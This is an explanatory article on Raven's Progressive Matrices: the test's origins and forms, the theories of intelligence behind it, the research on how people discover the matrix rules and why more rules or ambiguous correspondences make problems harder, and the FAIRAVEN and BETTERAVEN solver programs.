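# Raven's Progressive Matrices: how the test works and why it has been hard for machines

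## What is Raven's test, and what does a problem ask for?

Raven's Progressive Matrices is a non-verbal intelligence test that the English psychologist John C. Raven published in 1938. Each problem shows a grid of figures with the last one missing. The person taking the test works out what pattern the figures follow and picks the missing one from six or eight options. Clinics, armies and employers have used the test for most of a century. Since the 1960s, researchers have also written programs to solve it (Yang and Kunda, *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, 2023).

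The real problems are kept secret because people who have seen the answers can't take the test fairly, so researchers who write about it make up imitations. Here is one, with words in place of the pictures. Every figure is an outline with some dots inside.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | circle, 1 dot | square, 2 dots | triangle, 3 dots |
| Row 2 | square, 2 dots | triangle, 3 dots | circle, 4 dots |
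| Row 3 | triangle, 3 dots | circle, 4 dots | ? |

The outlines in the first row are a circle, a square and a triangle, and the second row has the same shapes in a different order. The third row has a triangle and a circle, so the missing outline is a square. The number of dots goes 1, 2, 3 in the first row and 2, 3, 4 in the second. The third row begins 3, 4, so the missing figure needs five. The answer is a square with five dots. Reading down the columns gives the same result.

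The *matrix* is the whole grid, usually three by three. A *cell* is one position in the matrix together with the figure in it. An *element* is a separate part of a figure, so each cell here has two elements, the outline and the group of dots. An *attribute* is a property of an element that can vary, such as shape, size, shade, number or position. A *rule* determines how an attribute or an element changes along a row or column. This matrix has one rule for the shape of the outline and another for the number of dots. The two rules are independent, so working out the outline doesn't tell you how many dots to expect.

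The options under the matrix make up the *answer set*, and the wrong ones are *distractors*. An answer set for the outline-and-dots problem could look like this:

| Option | How it relates to the matrix |
|---|---|
| square, 5 dots | the right answer |
| square, 4 dots | right outline, wrong number |
| circle, 5 dots | right number, wrong outline |
| triangle, 5 dots | right number, wrong outline |
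| circle, 4 dots | same as the cells above and to the left of the gap |
| triangle, 3 dots | same as the cell diagonally next to the gap |
| square, 2 dots | same as a cell further away |
| solid black cell | unlike anything in the matrix |

*Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package* (Epifania, Brancaccio and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes new problems of this type, including the wrong options, or distractors. The distractors follow a scheme that sorts the wrong options in Raven's own tests into four kinds. An "incomplete correlate" is the right answer with one feature changed, like the square with four dots. A "repetition" copies a cell next to the gap. A "wrong principle" option follows a rule other than the real one, or copies a cell further from the gap. A "difference" option looks like nothing in the matrix. The reason for sorting them is that people's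 mistakes don't seem to be random. Somebody who chooses the square with four dots has probably found the outline rule but made a mistake with the dots, whereas somebody who chooses the circle with four dots may only be matching a cell beside the gap.

Problems in the test itself can have more than two rules. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990), a study of college students taking the hardest form, gives a sample problem with three. Each row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square, and also a dark, a striped and a clear set of lines. The lines keep the same angle along a row and change angle from one row to the next. Two of the eight options have only the right shape, and another has only the right shading. Even so, this sample imitates one of the easiest problems in that form. Harder ones have more rules, or rules that are more difficult to spot, and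 a single cell can hold up to five elements.

### Where the test came from

In the mid-1930s Raven was working for Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist who was studying how much inheritance and environment each contributed to what doctors then called mental deficiency. Penrose needed scores for the children whom schools had singled out and for their parents, brothers and sisters. That meant testing adults and children of all ages at home, at school and at work.

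The intelligence tests then in use were poorly suited to the study. Yang and Kunda point out that a full-length test took hours, that some of the people in the study could not read, and that many workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions. Raven also complained that relatives kept trying to help. The scores were hard to interpret, because a long test mixes many abilities into one number. The study needed a short test without words that people could understand more or less by looking at it.

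Raven and Penrose described their first version in 1936, and all later forms derive from the test Raven published in 1938. It spread quickly, for the same practical reasons that had led Raven to develop it. From 1942, everyone entering the British armed forces took a 20-minute version.

### What Raven meant it to measure

Raven had studied with the psychologist Charles Spearman and based the test on Spearman's theory of intelligence. Spearman had noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. This tendency is usually measured by a correlation, a number that is 0 when two sets of scores have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly. In Spearman's figures for schoolchildren, marks in Classics correlated .83 with marks in French and .63 even with marks in music. Spearman proposed that performance on each task depends on a single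 general factor, *g*, which would explain these correlations, and on abilities specific to that task.

Not everybody accepted this. Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist of the time, showed that the same correlations could arise without a general factor if each task drew on its own sample of a very large number of small abilities. The correlations are among the best-established findings in psychology, and the argument is over what causes them. Because they describe differences between people, *g* measures where a person stands relative to others and doesn't identify a part of anybody's mind.

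Spearman distinguished two sides of *g*. *Eductive ability* is the ability to make sense of something new and confusing, mostly by seeing how its parts relate. *Reproductive ability* is the ability to take in, remember and repeat what one has learned. Raven wrote the matrices to test eductive ability and a vocabulary test, the Mill Hill Vocabulary Scale, to test reproductive ability. Nobody has memorised that the outline-and-dots problem ends in a square with five dots, so everyone has to work it out, whereas thinking harder seldom helps someone who doesn't know the meaning of a rare word.

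Most psychologists now say that the matrices measure *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. Raymond Cattell introduced the term in 1943, five years after Raven published the test. He contrasted it with crystallized intelligence, which he described as habits of judgement in a particular field. People use fluid ability to build these habits, which then work without fresh insight. Lovett and Forbus (2017) note in *Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning* that "fluid intelligence" has mostly replaced "eductive ability", and many writers treat the two as synonyms.

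Spearman's distinction isn't quite the same as Cattell's, though. Spearman saw eductive and reproductive ability as two components of one thing, neither of which worked without the other, while Cattell saw fluid and crystallized intelligence as separate factors. Yang and Kunda compare factors to height and weight, which are correlated but distinct measurements, so one can work out how much each contributes to athletic performance. It therefore makes sense on Cattell's view, but not on Spearman's, to ask how much of the difference between two people's scores comes from each ability.

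Some of the evidence for separating the two abilities came from brain injury. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, argues from the two men's letters that Cattell took the distinction from the psychologist Donald Hebb and renamed it. Hebb had been testing patients after brain surgery, including a 30-year-old man who had lost part of his right temporal lobe at 22. The man's language scores were one and a half standard deviations above average, but he scored below average on tests without language and failed one of them completely. A single patient can't settle a theory of intelligence, but his scores are hard to reconcile with the view that the two abilities always rise and fall together. Cattell added that fluid ability grows until adolescence and then slowly declines, so adults increasingly depend on what they have already learned.

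### The forms, and the order of the problems

The original test, now called the Standard Progressive Matrices, covers the widest range of ability. In 1947 Raven added an easier form and a harder one to distinguish more finely among people at each end of that range.

| Form | Year | Problems | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1938 | 60, in sets A to E of 12 each | the general population |
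| Coloured | 1947 | 36, in sets A, Ab and B of 12 each | young children, older people, people with cognitive difficulties |
| Advanced | 1947 | 12 in Set I and 36 in Set II | adults and students of above-average ability |

The Coloured form reuses the first two sets of the Standard form and puts a new set of intermediate difficulty between them. The colour is mainly to keep children interested. There is also a version of this form made of boards, each with a piece missing, so that an examiner can demonstrate the task to people who are deaf or cannot follow spoken instructions by moving a piece into the gap. The Advanced form began in 1943 as a draft for the British War Office, which wanted a test that could distinguish between able officer candidates. Its Set II originally had 48 problems, but 12 added nothing to the spread of scores and were removed in 1962.

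By the 1990s, average scores on the Standard form had been rising for decades, so too many people were getting nearly everything right. The problems had also become so well known that candidates could prepare for them. In 1998 the publishers released a harder version, along with "parallel" versions whose new problems matched the old ones in difficulty.

The current edition, Raven's 2, has 60 problems in five sets, but nobody has to do all of them. *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments* (Faber, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), which used the German version, reports that children aged four to eight usually take sets A to C and have 30 minutes, while people aged nine to 69 take sets B to E in 45 minutes. The norms, the scores that everyone else's results are compared with, come from 1,200 healthy people in six European countries. Earlier forms mostly had no time limit because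 timing made the scores less valid, but examiners could time Set II of the Advanced form when they wanted to measure speed.

In the older forms, a three-by-three matrix comes with eight options, and the smaller formats come with six. Someone guessing at random would therefore get 12.5% of the three-by-three matrices right on average. The Standard form has 24 of the smaller problems and 36 of the larger ones, so random guessing would average about 8.5 points out of 60.

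The word "progressive" refers to the order of the problems, which Yang and Kunda compare to a ladder whose rungs are close enough together for anybody to start climbing. They go through the Standard form from beginning to end, using their own imitations of its problems. The first problem is a single patterned image with a piece cut out, rather than a matrix, and nearly everybody sees at once which piece fits. Soon the pattern changes from left to right and from top to bottom, so copying what lies around the hole no longer works. Two-by-two matrices come next, first ones that a person can solve by eye and then ones that need a more abstract relation. The first three-by-three matrix is also easy, so that nobody has to cope with a new layout and a new kind of rule at once. After that the rules involve number, then logical combinations of figures, then shapes that trade places from row to row,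 and the last problems combine several rules.

This design takes the place of the instructions another test would give. On the first problems the examiner shows which option is right, by pointing if necessary, but never explains why, because the test is supposed to measure whether people can find the pattern for themselves. They learn from the examiner only that there is a gap and that exactly one of the options belongs in it. Some of this remains in the current edition, Raven's 2. Shimi and Charalambidou (2026), in *When Attention Fails Memory*, gave it to 41 adults, 19 of whom had an intellectual disability, and all of them first did a sample problem with guidance and correction of any mistake.

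Making each problem a little harder than the one before also lets the total score work something like a reading on a ruler, because a person who fails one problem will probably fail most of those that follow. According to his private notes, which Carpenter and colleagues used, Raven aimed to write a series of similar, overlapping problems that would need different abilities. He ranked the types of problem by intuition and clinical experience. Later editors kept and ordered problems according to how many people got them wrong, without any theory of why. Among 2,256 British adults who took Set II of the Advanced form, error rates rose almost steadily from near zero on the first problems to very high on the last. Some of the errors at the end were problems that people never reached, so the end of the test measures speed as well as ability.

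### Why psychologists put it at the centre of ability tests

Lovett and Forbus note that people who do well on the matrices also tend to do well on verbal and mathematical tests, even though the matrices are made only of shapes.

The best-known picture of this is a map from Marshalek, Lohman and Snow (1983), *The complexity continuum in the radex and hierarchical models of intelligence*. They gave 241 high-school students a wide range of ability tests and placed the tests so that those with higher correlations were closer together. The matrices were near the middle, next to other difficult reasoning tests, including some made of letters. Simple tests were towards the edge and clustered by content, with verbal, numerical and spatial tests in separate regions. Tests nearer the middle correlated more strongly with the general factor. The layout depends on which tests are included, so one map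 alone would not prove much, but Carpenter and colleagues report that maps from several different collections of data were remarkably alike.

The correlations between Raven's and Wechsler scores are substantial but far from perfect. *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence II* (Soulières, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) compared the Standard form of Raven's with the Wechsler scales, a widely used intelligence test made up of ten or more subtests, many of them spoken. Among 39 typical adults the correlation was .53, which means that differences on one test account for a little over a quarter of the differences on the other. Among 32 adults with Asperger syndrome it was .70. Among 27 typical children it was .33, which is too weak to rule out chance in a group that small.

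Faber and colleagues found a correlation of .65 between Raven's 2 and a vocabulary test in 96 hospital patients, or .73 after allowing for measurement error in both tests. This is striking because Raven thought the matrices did not measure vocabulary, though it fits Spearman's view that the two abilities go together. But the result probably overstates the link in the general population, because the patients ranged from severely ill to healthy, and a wide spread of ability raises correlations. The typical adults in the Wechsler comparison were mostly above average, and a narrow spread lowers correlations.

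The matrices are also not interchangeable with a full intelligence test, even though they sit in the middle of the map. On average, the adults with Asperger syndrome scored higher than about 74% of people on the matrices, but higher than only about 47% on the Wechsler scales.

Scores on these puzzles about shapes are closely related to scores on other tests. Marshalek and colleagues suggested that this is because complicated tasks of any kind make people form a plan, monitor it and change it when it fails, and the matrices require a lot of this. This was a guess based on patterns in test scores, and checking it required watching people solve the problems.

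## How do people work out the rules?

Carpenter and colleagues studied how people solve the problems by watching them take the test. Twelve students at Carnegie Mellon University worked through 34 problems from the Advanced form, saying aloud what they noticed and what they were guessing while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Another 22 students silently solved 40 problems, about half of which came from the Standard form, and then explained which rules had led them to each answer.

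Talking can change how people think, so another 19 students took the test without talking or eye tracking. They got 25% of the problems wrong, compared with 33% for the students who talked, but they found the same problems hard.

Carpenter and colleagues turned these records into a theory of how people solve the matrices. They also wrote two computer programs based on it, because a theory must spell out every step before a computer can run it. Much of the later research on the test uses or disputes this theory.

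### The five types of rule

Five types of rule cover 32 of the 34 problems.

| Rule | What happens along a row | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in a row | An attribute stays the same in all three cells but changes from row to row | three black squares, with three white squares in the row below |
| Pairwise progression | A number, size or position goes up or down from each cell to the next | one dot, two dots, three dots |
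| Figure addition or subtraction | The first two figures combine to make the third, or one taken from the other leaves the third | a horizontal line, a vertical line, a plus sign |
| Distribution of three values | Three different values appear once each, in any order | circle, square, triangle |
| Distribution of two values | An element appears in two of the cells and is missing from the other | star, star, no star |

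Distribution of two values rarely appears alone. Suppose the first cell contains a star and a cross, the second a star and a ring, and the third a cross and a ring. Each element appears in exactly two of the three cells. Little, Lewandowsky and Craig (2014), in *Working memory capacity and fluid abilities*, describe the same rule as the logical operation "exclusive or", in which elements found in only one of the first two cells go into the third and elements found in both are left out. The rule is hard to spot because the solver has to treat a missing element as part of the pattern.

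In the outline-and-dots problem, the dots follow a pairwise progression and the outlines follow a distribution of three values. A problem can also use the same type of rule twice. For example, three shapes and three shades in every row count as two rules.

Sometimes two types of rule fit the same row. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of three arrows pointing to twelve, four and eight o'clock. One person might see three directions that each appear once, and another might see an arrow turning 120 degrees at each step. Both rules lead to the right answer, but the turning arrow is easier to remember, because one direction and the size of the turn give you the rest.

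On 21 of the problems, some students described a change from cell to cell and others only listed the values. Those who described a change got 31% wrong, and those who only listed the values got 53% wrong. That doesn't prove that describing a change helped, since the strongest students preferred to do so anyway.

### Finding a rule and checking it

In the outline-and-dots problem it is obvious that dots go with dots and outlines with outlines, although in harder problems just working out which parts belong together can be difficult. Someone who starts with the dots would go through these steps:

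1. **Compare neighbouring cells.** The first row has one dot, then two, then three, so there is one more each time.
2. **Propose a rule.** Every cell has one more dot than the cell to its left.
3. **Check it on the second row.** This row has two, three and four dots, so the rule fits.
4. **Apply it to the third row.** This row has three dots and then four, so the missing cell has five.
5. **Start again with the next attribute,** while remembering "five dots".

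The rule for the outlines is a little harder to find. Comparing the circle with the square, and the square with the triangle, only shows that the shapes differ. The solver has to look at all three cells together to see that each shape appears once in the row. The second row confirms the rule, so the missing shape in the third row is a square.

The third step matters because several rules can produce the same three cells in a single row. A row of one, two and three dots fits a progression, but it also fits figure addition, because one and two make three, and a distribution of three values, because one, two and three dots appear once each. Suppose the second row has two, three and four dots. Addition would have given two, three and five, and a distribution would have given one, two and three in some order, so only the progression fits both rows.

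Someone who settled on addition after one row would look for a cell with seven dots. None of the eight options has seven, so they would notice the mistake. In another problem, one of the options might fit the wrong rule, and they would have no sign that they had made a mistake.

The students did work in small steps like these. One fairly typical student looked at the cells and options of an easy problem 60 separate times before choosing. The student first looked back and forth between the first two cells, then named the three shapes, noticed the lines running through them, and mentioned the shading of the lines and finally their angle.

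To see the effect of extra rules, Carpenter and colleagues compared problems that used the distribution-of-three-values rule one, two or three times. Students scanned whole rows or columns about 7 times with one rule, 11 times with two and 25 times with three. They also compared pairs of cells more often (about 2, 6 and 16 times), but the comparisons didn't get longer. So people seem to handle complicated problems by repeating the same simple steps more times.

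The students also found the rules one by one. On problems with two rules, they stated the first after about ten seconds and the second about ten seconds later. On problems with three, the gap between statements grew to about 24 seconds. Students stated two rules together only four times in 37, and three of those times it took about twice as long as a single rule. These timings and eye movements are based on very little data. The eye movements come from six of the better students, who together solved only five three-rule problems that Carpenter and colleagues could use.

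### Why more rules make a problem harder

Suppose the outline-and-dots problem also had rules for shade and size. By the time solvers get to size, they have to remember "five dots", "square" and "grey", as well as which attributes are left to explain and which guesses have failed. Carpenter and colleagues call this *goal management*, which means splitting a problem into sub-goals and keeping track of which are solved.

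Goal management depends on *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can hold and work on at once. Each extra rule adds another result to hold. It also adds more variation to ignore while working on the other rules, which may be why the gaps between rules grew from 10 seconds to 24.

The errors mostly fit this account. This table shows the percentage of wrong answers for each kind of problem. It leaves out constant rules, which made almost no difference.

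| Rules in the problem | 12 students who talked | 22 students who worked in silence |
|---|---|---|
| One progression | 6% | 9% |
| One addition or subtraction | 17% | 13% |
| One distribution of three values | 29% | 25% |
| Two distributions of three values | 29% | 21% |
| Two different types | 48% | 54% |
| Three distributions of three values | 66% | 77% |
| Three or four distributions of two values | 56% | 42% |
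| Four rules, mixing distributions of two and three values | 59% | 54% |

Progression is the easiest of these rules because a solver can spot it from two cells. The others require looking at all three cells in the row, and students who got stuck often kept looking for a single relation between neighbouring cells that would explain the whole row.

The number of rules alone accounted for 57% of the variation in difficulty between problems for the students who talked. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of rules. A second distribution-of-three-values rule made no difference, and in many of the problems with several rules it was also hard to tell which parts belonged together.

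The students' comments give more direct evidence. When they got a problem with two or three rules wrong, they had failed to mention at least one important attribute 59% of the time, compared with 20% when they got it right. Carpenter and colleagues estimate from this that about half of the mistakes on these problems happened because the student hadn't finished analysing the matrix.

They also tested goal management with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle unrelated to matrices. A player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The method is to move everything above the bottom disc before moving that disc, which requires first moving everything above the next disc, and so on. Forty-five students learned this method beforehand, so they only had to carry it out without losing their place.

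Errors on the puzzle correlated .77 with errors on Raven's test, about as high as the usual correlation between two sittings of Raven's itself. Without the lowest scorers, the correlation was .57. Students made more mistakes on moves that needed more new sub-goals, especially if they had low Raven's scores. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the puzzle also takes some abstract thinking, because players have to recognise the same situation in many different arrangements of discs. Goal management therefore can't explain the whole correlation.

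### Building the answer or eliminating options

So far the solver has worked out the missing figure before looking at the options, which researchers call *constructive matching*. In *response elimination*, the solver instead tries the options in the gap and rejects those that look wrong. For example, a solver might try the circle with four dots, see that the third row would then have two circles, and move on to another option.

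Von Gugelberg (2026), in *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests*, traces the distinction to Snow, who helped create the map of ability tests. Snow recorded people's eye movements as they worked on Raven's matrices, then asked them how they had solved the problems. Those who built the answer first tended to score higher.

Later researchers found a mixed strategy too, in which people find one rule, reject every option that breaks it, and then look for the next. In the outline-and-dots problem, a solver who works out that the answer has five dots is left with a square, a circle and a triangle, and then uses the outline rule to choose the square. This saves some memory, because the solver can drop the wrong options instead of remembering "five dots".

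Eye tracking can show which strategy people use. In *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures*, von Gugelberg and Troche (2025) tracked the eyes of 164 people who finished the Advanced form. Better reasoners looked back and forth between the matrix and the options less often (a correlation of −.67), spent more of their time on the matrix (.59) and waited longer before first looking at the options (.61). *The Development of Relational Reasoning* (2023) reports the same link between constructive matching and better performance in children and adults.

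It is less clear whether elimination causes low scores or whether people fall back on it when a problem is too hard for them. Some earlier studies found that people switched to elimination as the test got harder, and others found the opposite. The hard problems in Raven's test come last, so a change in strategy could result from either difficulty or practice.

Von Gugelberg avoided this problem by using a different matrix test, which mixes easy and hard problems, and recorded the eye movements of 300 people. On harder problems, people switched between the matrix and the options less often and spent more of their time on the matrix, and good reasoners changed in this way more than others. But people also looked at the options sooner on harder problems, which is a sign of less constructive matching. People also differed more in how their behaviour changed over the course of the test than in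 how they reacted to difficulty.

The meaning of a score depends partly on the strategy used. Carpenter and colleagues describe a study of 425 US Navy recruits in which low scorers' results on Raven's test hardly correlated with their results on a broad set of aptitude tests (.08). After training that steered them away from strategies such as elimination, the correlation rose to .43. The training made no difference among high scorers, probably because they were already analysing the matrices.

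### FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN

FAIRAVEN, the first of the two programs, imitates an average student in the study, and BETTERAVEN imitates one of the best. Both consist of many small if-then instructions, each of which runs when certain information is in the program's memory. For example, one instruction proposes a progression if the number of circles goes up by one from the first cell to the second and again from the second to the third.

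Neither program took pictures as input. Carpenter and colleagues asked a separate group of people to describe each cell, and typed in the most common descriptions by hand, such as a diamond with a dark vertical line. They were trying to explain why some people do better than others, and argued that leaving out the pictures didn't matter for this, because the students had no trouble seeing the figures and because Raven's scores correlate highly with scores on reasoning tests that have no pictures. They accepted that seeing the figures could add to a problem's difficulty.

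FAIRAVEN has 121 instructions. It goes through the first row, then the second, works out what the missing cell should contain, and picks the option that fits best. It solved 23 of the 34 problems, the same as the median student. Its mistakes were more all-or-nothing, though. It got none of the easier problems wrong and 90% of the harder ones, while students with similar scores got 17% and 70% wrong. FAIRAVEN failed for several reasons:

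- It had no rule for a distribution of two values.
- It expected every element in one cell to have a partner in the next.
- If it paired up the wrong elements at the start, it couldn't go back and try another pairing.
- When several rules showed up at once, it tried to confirm them all together and lost track.

BETTERAVEN fixes these problems. It can pair an element with nothing, so it can find distributions of two values. It also has a goal monitor, made up of 15 instructions that set sub-goals, record which ones the program has met, and make it go back when a guess fails. The monitor allows only one rule at a time, in a fixed order: constant, progression, distribution of three values, addition or subtraction, and distribution of two values. In the outline-and-dots problem, BETTERAVEN would therefore try a progression for the dots before trying addition.

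BETTERAVEN solved 32 of the 34 problems, missing only the two that don't fit any of the five types of rule. It also described the patterns much as people do. For 52 of the 59 attributes that Carpenter and colleagues compared, it found the rule most common among the better students.

They then removed parts of BETTERAVEN to see which ones mattered. Without the rule for distributions of two values, it solved 23 problems, the same number as FAIRAVEN. They also made versions in which rules and goals competed for space in memory. A version that could hold only three rules before it began to lose goals solved 21 problems, one that could hold four solved 24, and one that could hold five solved 28. Changing the memory limit therefore produced scores ranging roughly from those of an average student to those of a very good one.

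The score of 32 is weaker evidence about reasoning in general than it looks. Carpenter and colleagues drew up their list of rules by studying the test, then ran the program on problems from the same test, so it only had to recognise which rules applied, not invent any. They argue that the students didn't have to invent most of the rules either, since every student correctly described each type of rule on at least some problems, except distribution of two values.

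BETTERAVEN also keeps track better than people do. It took the same number of steps to find each rule whether a problem had two rules or three, whereas the students slowed down when there were three.

### Does the theory predict which problems are hard?

One way to test the theory is to write new problems from it and see whether they are as hard as it predicts. The problems in the Abstract Reasoning Test follow the five types of rule, and scores on it correlate .78 with scores on the Advanced form. In *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices*, Lozano, Embretson and Revuelta (2025) analysed the answers of 765 military recruits to 34 problems from this test. They had left out 53 recruits who answered at least one problem in under a second, which suggested an accidental click.

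The rules and three features of the drawings explained 70% of the variation in how hard the problems were. The features were whether shapes overlap, whether matching shapes are distorted, and whether separate shapes look like one larger shape. A problem's position in the test did not improve the prediction.

That is a strong result, but the test was designed so that little besides the rules would make a problem hard. Raven wrote his problems without this list of rules, so a prediction for the real test would probably be worse. Part of the 70% may also come from the drawings, which FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN were not given because people had already turned them into words.

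### Do people learn the rules during the test?

In Carpenter and colleagues' theory, people's abilities stay the same from the first problem to the last, but Raven thought people learned during the test. Because the test reuses the same few rules, Lozano and colleagues could estimate how much harder or easier each rule became every time a recruit encountered it.

Only progression became easier for the recruits in general. Constant rules, distributions of two values, and problems with overlapping or merged shapes became harder, while distributions of three values showed no clear change. Addition and subtraction became harder on average but easier for 19% of the recruits, and distorted shapes became easier for 37%. Recruits who improved more on either of these two types tended to do better on a separate set of ability tests, though the correlations were small (.25 for addition and subtraction,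 .22 for distorted shapes). This is mild evidence that getting used to odd-looking shapes is part of what separates people, which Carpenter and colleagues doubted.

Lozano and colleagues suggest that a rule became harder with practice because the recruits got tired or lost interest. An earlier study of the real Advanced form had found that every rule became harder during the test, but unmeasured sources of difficulty in that study could have hidden any learning.

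The new result isn't conclusive either. None of the statistical models that Lozano and colleagues tried fitted the data well, and their own model doesn't allow for the possibility that two rules are harder together than separately. That model also gives progression the highest starting difficulty of the five rules, even though progression was the easiest for the students in 1990.

*Test Preparation in Figural Matrices Tests* (2021) notes that teaching people the rules beforehand can raise their scores substantially without changing their ability. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of ability if the person already knew which rules to look for.

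### Does working memory matter more on harder problems?

If people fail hard problems because they can't keep track of all the rules, working memory should matter most on those problems. For years the evidence seemed to contradict this prediction.

A 2011 study by Wiley and colleagues measured working memory with a single task in which people memorised letters while checking sums. Scores on this task correlated with Raven's scores at about .33. The correlation was no stronger for hard problems than for easy ones, but it was strongest for problems that used a new combination of rules. Wiley and colleagues suggested that rules from earlier problems make new ones harder to find, and that working memory helps people ignore the earlier rules.

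Little and colleagues thought a single task was too imprecise to show the effect, so they gave 126 people four working-memory tasks and averaged the results. The averages correlated .56 with scores on the Advanced form, and this time working memory did matter more on later problems and on problems with more rules. When they used only the earlier study's task, the correlation fell to .36 and the trend was too weak to tell from chance. They found no effect of new combinations of rules.

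Their simulations show why. Nearly everybody solves the first few problems, so success on those can't correlate much with anything. If working memory and the total score are closely related, the relationship has to come from the later problems.

This answers the objection to Carpenter and colleagues' theory but does little to confirm the theory. The same trend would appear under almost any explanation of why people with good working memory score higher. Little and colleagues acknowledge that the trend could have other causes, such as strong solvers thinking of possible rules faster.

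The question is still open. *The quadratic relationship between difficulty of intelligence test items and their correlations* (2015) reports a curved relationship, whereas Little and colleagues found a steady rise. *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning* (2025) reviews the evidence and concludes that the link with working memory doesn't consistently depend on the number of rules.

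Von Gugelberg studied how people solved the problems rather than how they scored, and found that working memory had no overall effect on any of the three eye-movement measures. That study also used only one memory task, repeating a sequence of highlighted squares, so it may have missed an effect for the reason Little and colleagues gave.

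## Why is it hard to tell which parts correspond?

A solver can't test a rule before deciding which element in one cell goes with which element in the next. For example, the solver can only check "one more dot each time" after pairing the dots in the first cell with the dots in the second, and not with the outline around them. Carpenter and colleagues call this step *correspondence finding*.

The number of possible matchings grows quickly with the number of elements. If each cell has two elements, there are 2 ways to pair those in the first cell with those in the second, and 2 ways to pair those in the second with those in the third, so a row of three cells allows 2 × 2 = 4 matchings. With *k* elements in each cell, there are *k*! = *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1 ways to pair the elements of neighbouring cells, and (*k*!)² matchings across the row. That makes 36 matchings for three elements, 576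 for four and 14,400 for five. These counts assume that every element has a partner in every cell. If an element may also be absent from some cells, two elements per cell allow 87 matchings, three allow 2,971 and four allow more than 160,000.

Solvers never consider most of these pairings because they look absurd. The difficulty arises when two pairings both look sensible, as in this matrix, where each cell has one shape above another.

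| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | circle above square | square above triangle | triangle above circle |
| Row 2 | square above triangle | triangle above circle | circle above square |
| Row 3 | triangle above circle | circle above square | ? |

Some people will match the shapes by position, top with top and bottom with bottom. The top shapes in the first row are then a circle, a square and a triangle, and the second row has the same three in a different order. This rule is called a distribution of three values. The third row has a triangle and a circle on top, so the missing top shape is a square. The bottom shapes follow the same type of rule, and the third row has a circle and a square there, so the answer is a square above a triangle.

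Other people will match by shape, circle with circle and square with square. In the first row, the circle is in the first and third cells, the square in the first and second, and the triangle in the second and third. Each shape appears in two cells and is missing from the third, which is a distribution of two values, and the second row works the same way. In the third row, the circle has already appeared twice, but the triangle and the square only once, so the missing cell must contain a triangle and a square.

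This rule doesn't determine which shape goes on top. If the answer choices include both arrangements, the solver must guess or notice that each shape is on top once and at the bottom once in every row. The square in the third row has only been at the bottom so far, so it goes on top. People who match by shape can therefore reach the right answer, but they need a harder rule and a second one.

### Rules of thumb for matching

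Lovett and Forbus list three heuristics that BETTERAVEN uses to match elements. It pairs identical shapes, pairs whatever shapes are left over, and allows a shape to pair with nothing. FAIRAVEN has only the first two. They are enough for the outline-and-dots problem, because the dots pair with the dots, which leaves the circle to pair with the square.

Pairing identical shapes can fail when a rule changes an element's shape from cell to cell, because two identical shapes may then belong to different rules. In the two-shape matrix, a solver who uses the first two heuristics would pair the square in the first cell with the square in the second, which leaves the circle to go with the triangle. Between the second and third cells, the solver would pair the two triangles, which leaves the square to go with the circle. One sequence is then square, square, circle and the other is circle, triangle,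 triangle. Neither fits any of the five types of rule.

When several elements are left over in each cell, the heuristic of pairing leftovers doesn't determine which of them go together. It also creates a false pair, like the circle and the triangle here, when an element has no partner.

The third heuristic avoids false pairs, but it allows far more matchings. Comparing neighbouring cells is also not enough, because an element can appear in the first and third cells but have no counterpart in the second. To find such a pattern, Lovett and Forbus's program has to compare the first and last cells directly and pair only identical shapes.

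This is why Lozano and colleagues expected a distribution of two values to be the hardest type of rule to find. Their own estimates support this only weakly. On their scale, where a higher number means a harder rule, a distribution of two values scored 0.21 and a distribution of three scored 0.05, with overlapping margins of error. Progression scored 1.02, the odd result described earlier. The students in 1990 provide better evidence, because a distribution of two values was the only type of rule that some of them never managed to describe.

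### How the drawing changes the difficulty

A test writer can make the matching easier or harder without changing the rules. Yang and Kunda describe a program called GeomGen that generates matrices in two styles. In one, the shapes change but stay in the same places, so matching by position works. In the other, the shapes look the same but their number and positions change, so matching by appearance works. They also describe the psychologist Ricardo Primi's distinction between "harmonic" matrices, in which the obvious grouping of the parts is the one the rules require, and "nonharmonic" ones, in which it is misleading. In an experiment by Wang and Su, problems became much harder for university students when an attribute irrelevant to the answer varied from cell to cell.

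One early attempt to measure such effects used 648 problems that students wrote following a fixed procedure. For each problem, they chose the types of rule, the direction in which each rule ran, and whether two rules in the drawing applied to separate elements, to different attributes of one element, or to different parts of one element. These three choices together explained about 40% of the differences in difficulty, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of the drawing from that of the rules.

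Lozano and colleagues separated the two by estimating the effect of each of three drawing features that the psychologist Susan Embretson, one of the team, had proposed in the 1990s.

| Feature | What it means | Effect on difficulty at the start of the test | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay | elements lie on top of each other | −0.50 | 1.7 times as high |
| Distortion | matching elements are bent or stretched | 0.00 | unchanged |
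| Fusion | separate elements look like one larger one | −0.91 | 2.5 times as high |

The effects are in logits, a unit based on the logarithm of the odds. Surprisingly, problems with tangled drawings were easier. For a recruit with a 50% chance of solving a problem, overlay would raise the chance to about 62% and fusion to about 71%. An earlier analysis of the Advanced form also linked fusion and, weakly, overlay to easier problems, but it linked distortion to harder ones. In the new data, overlay and fusion became harder with practice, so their advantage would disappear after seven or eight such problems.

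But these numbers come from comparing different problems. Each problem had the same drawing features in all three versions of the recruits' test, so nobody saw the same rules drawn more clearly. A problem with fused shapes could be easy for some other reason.

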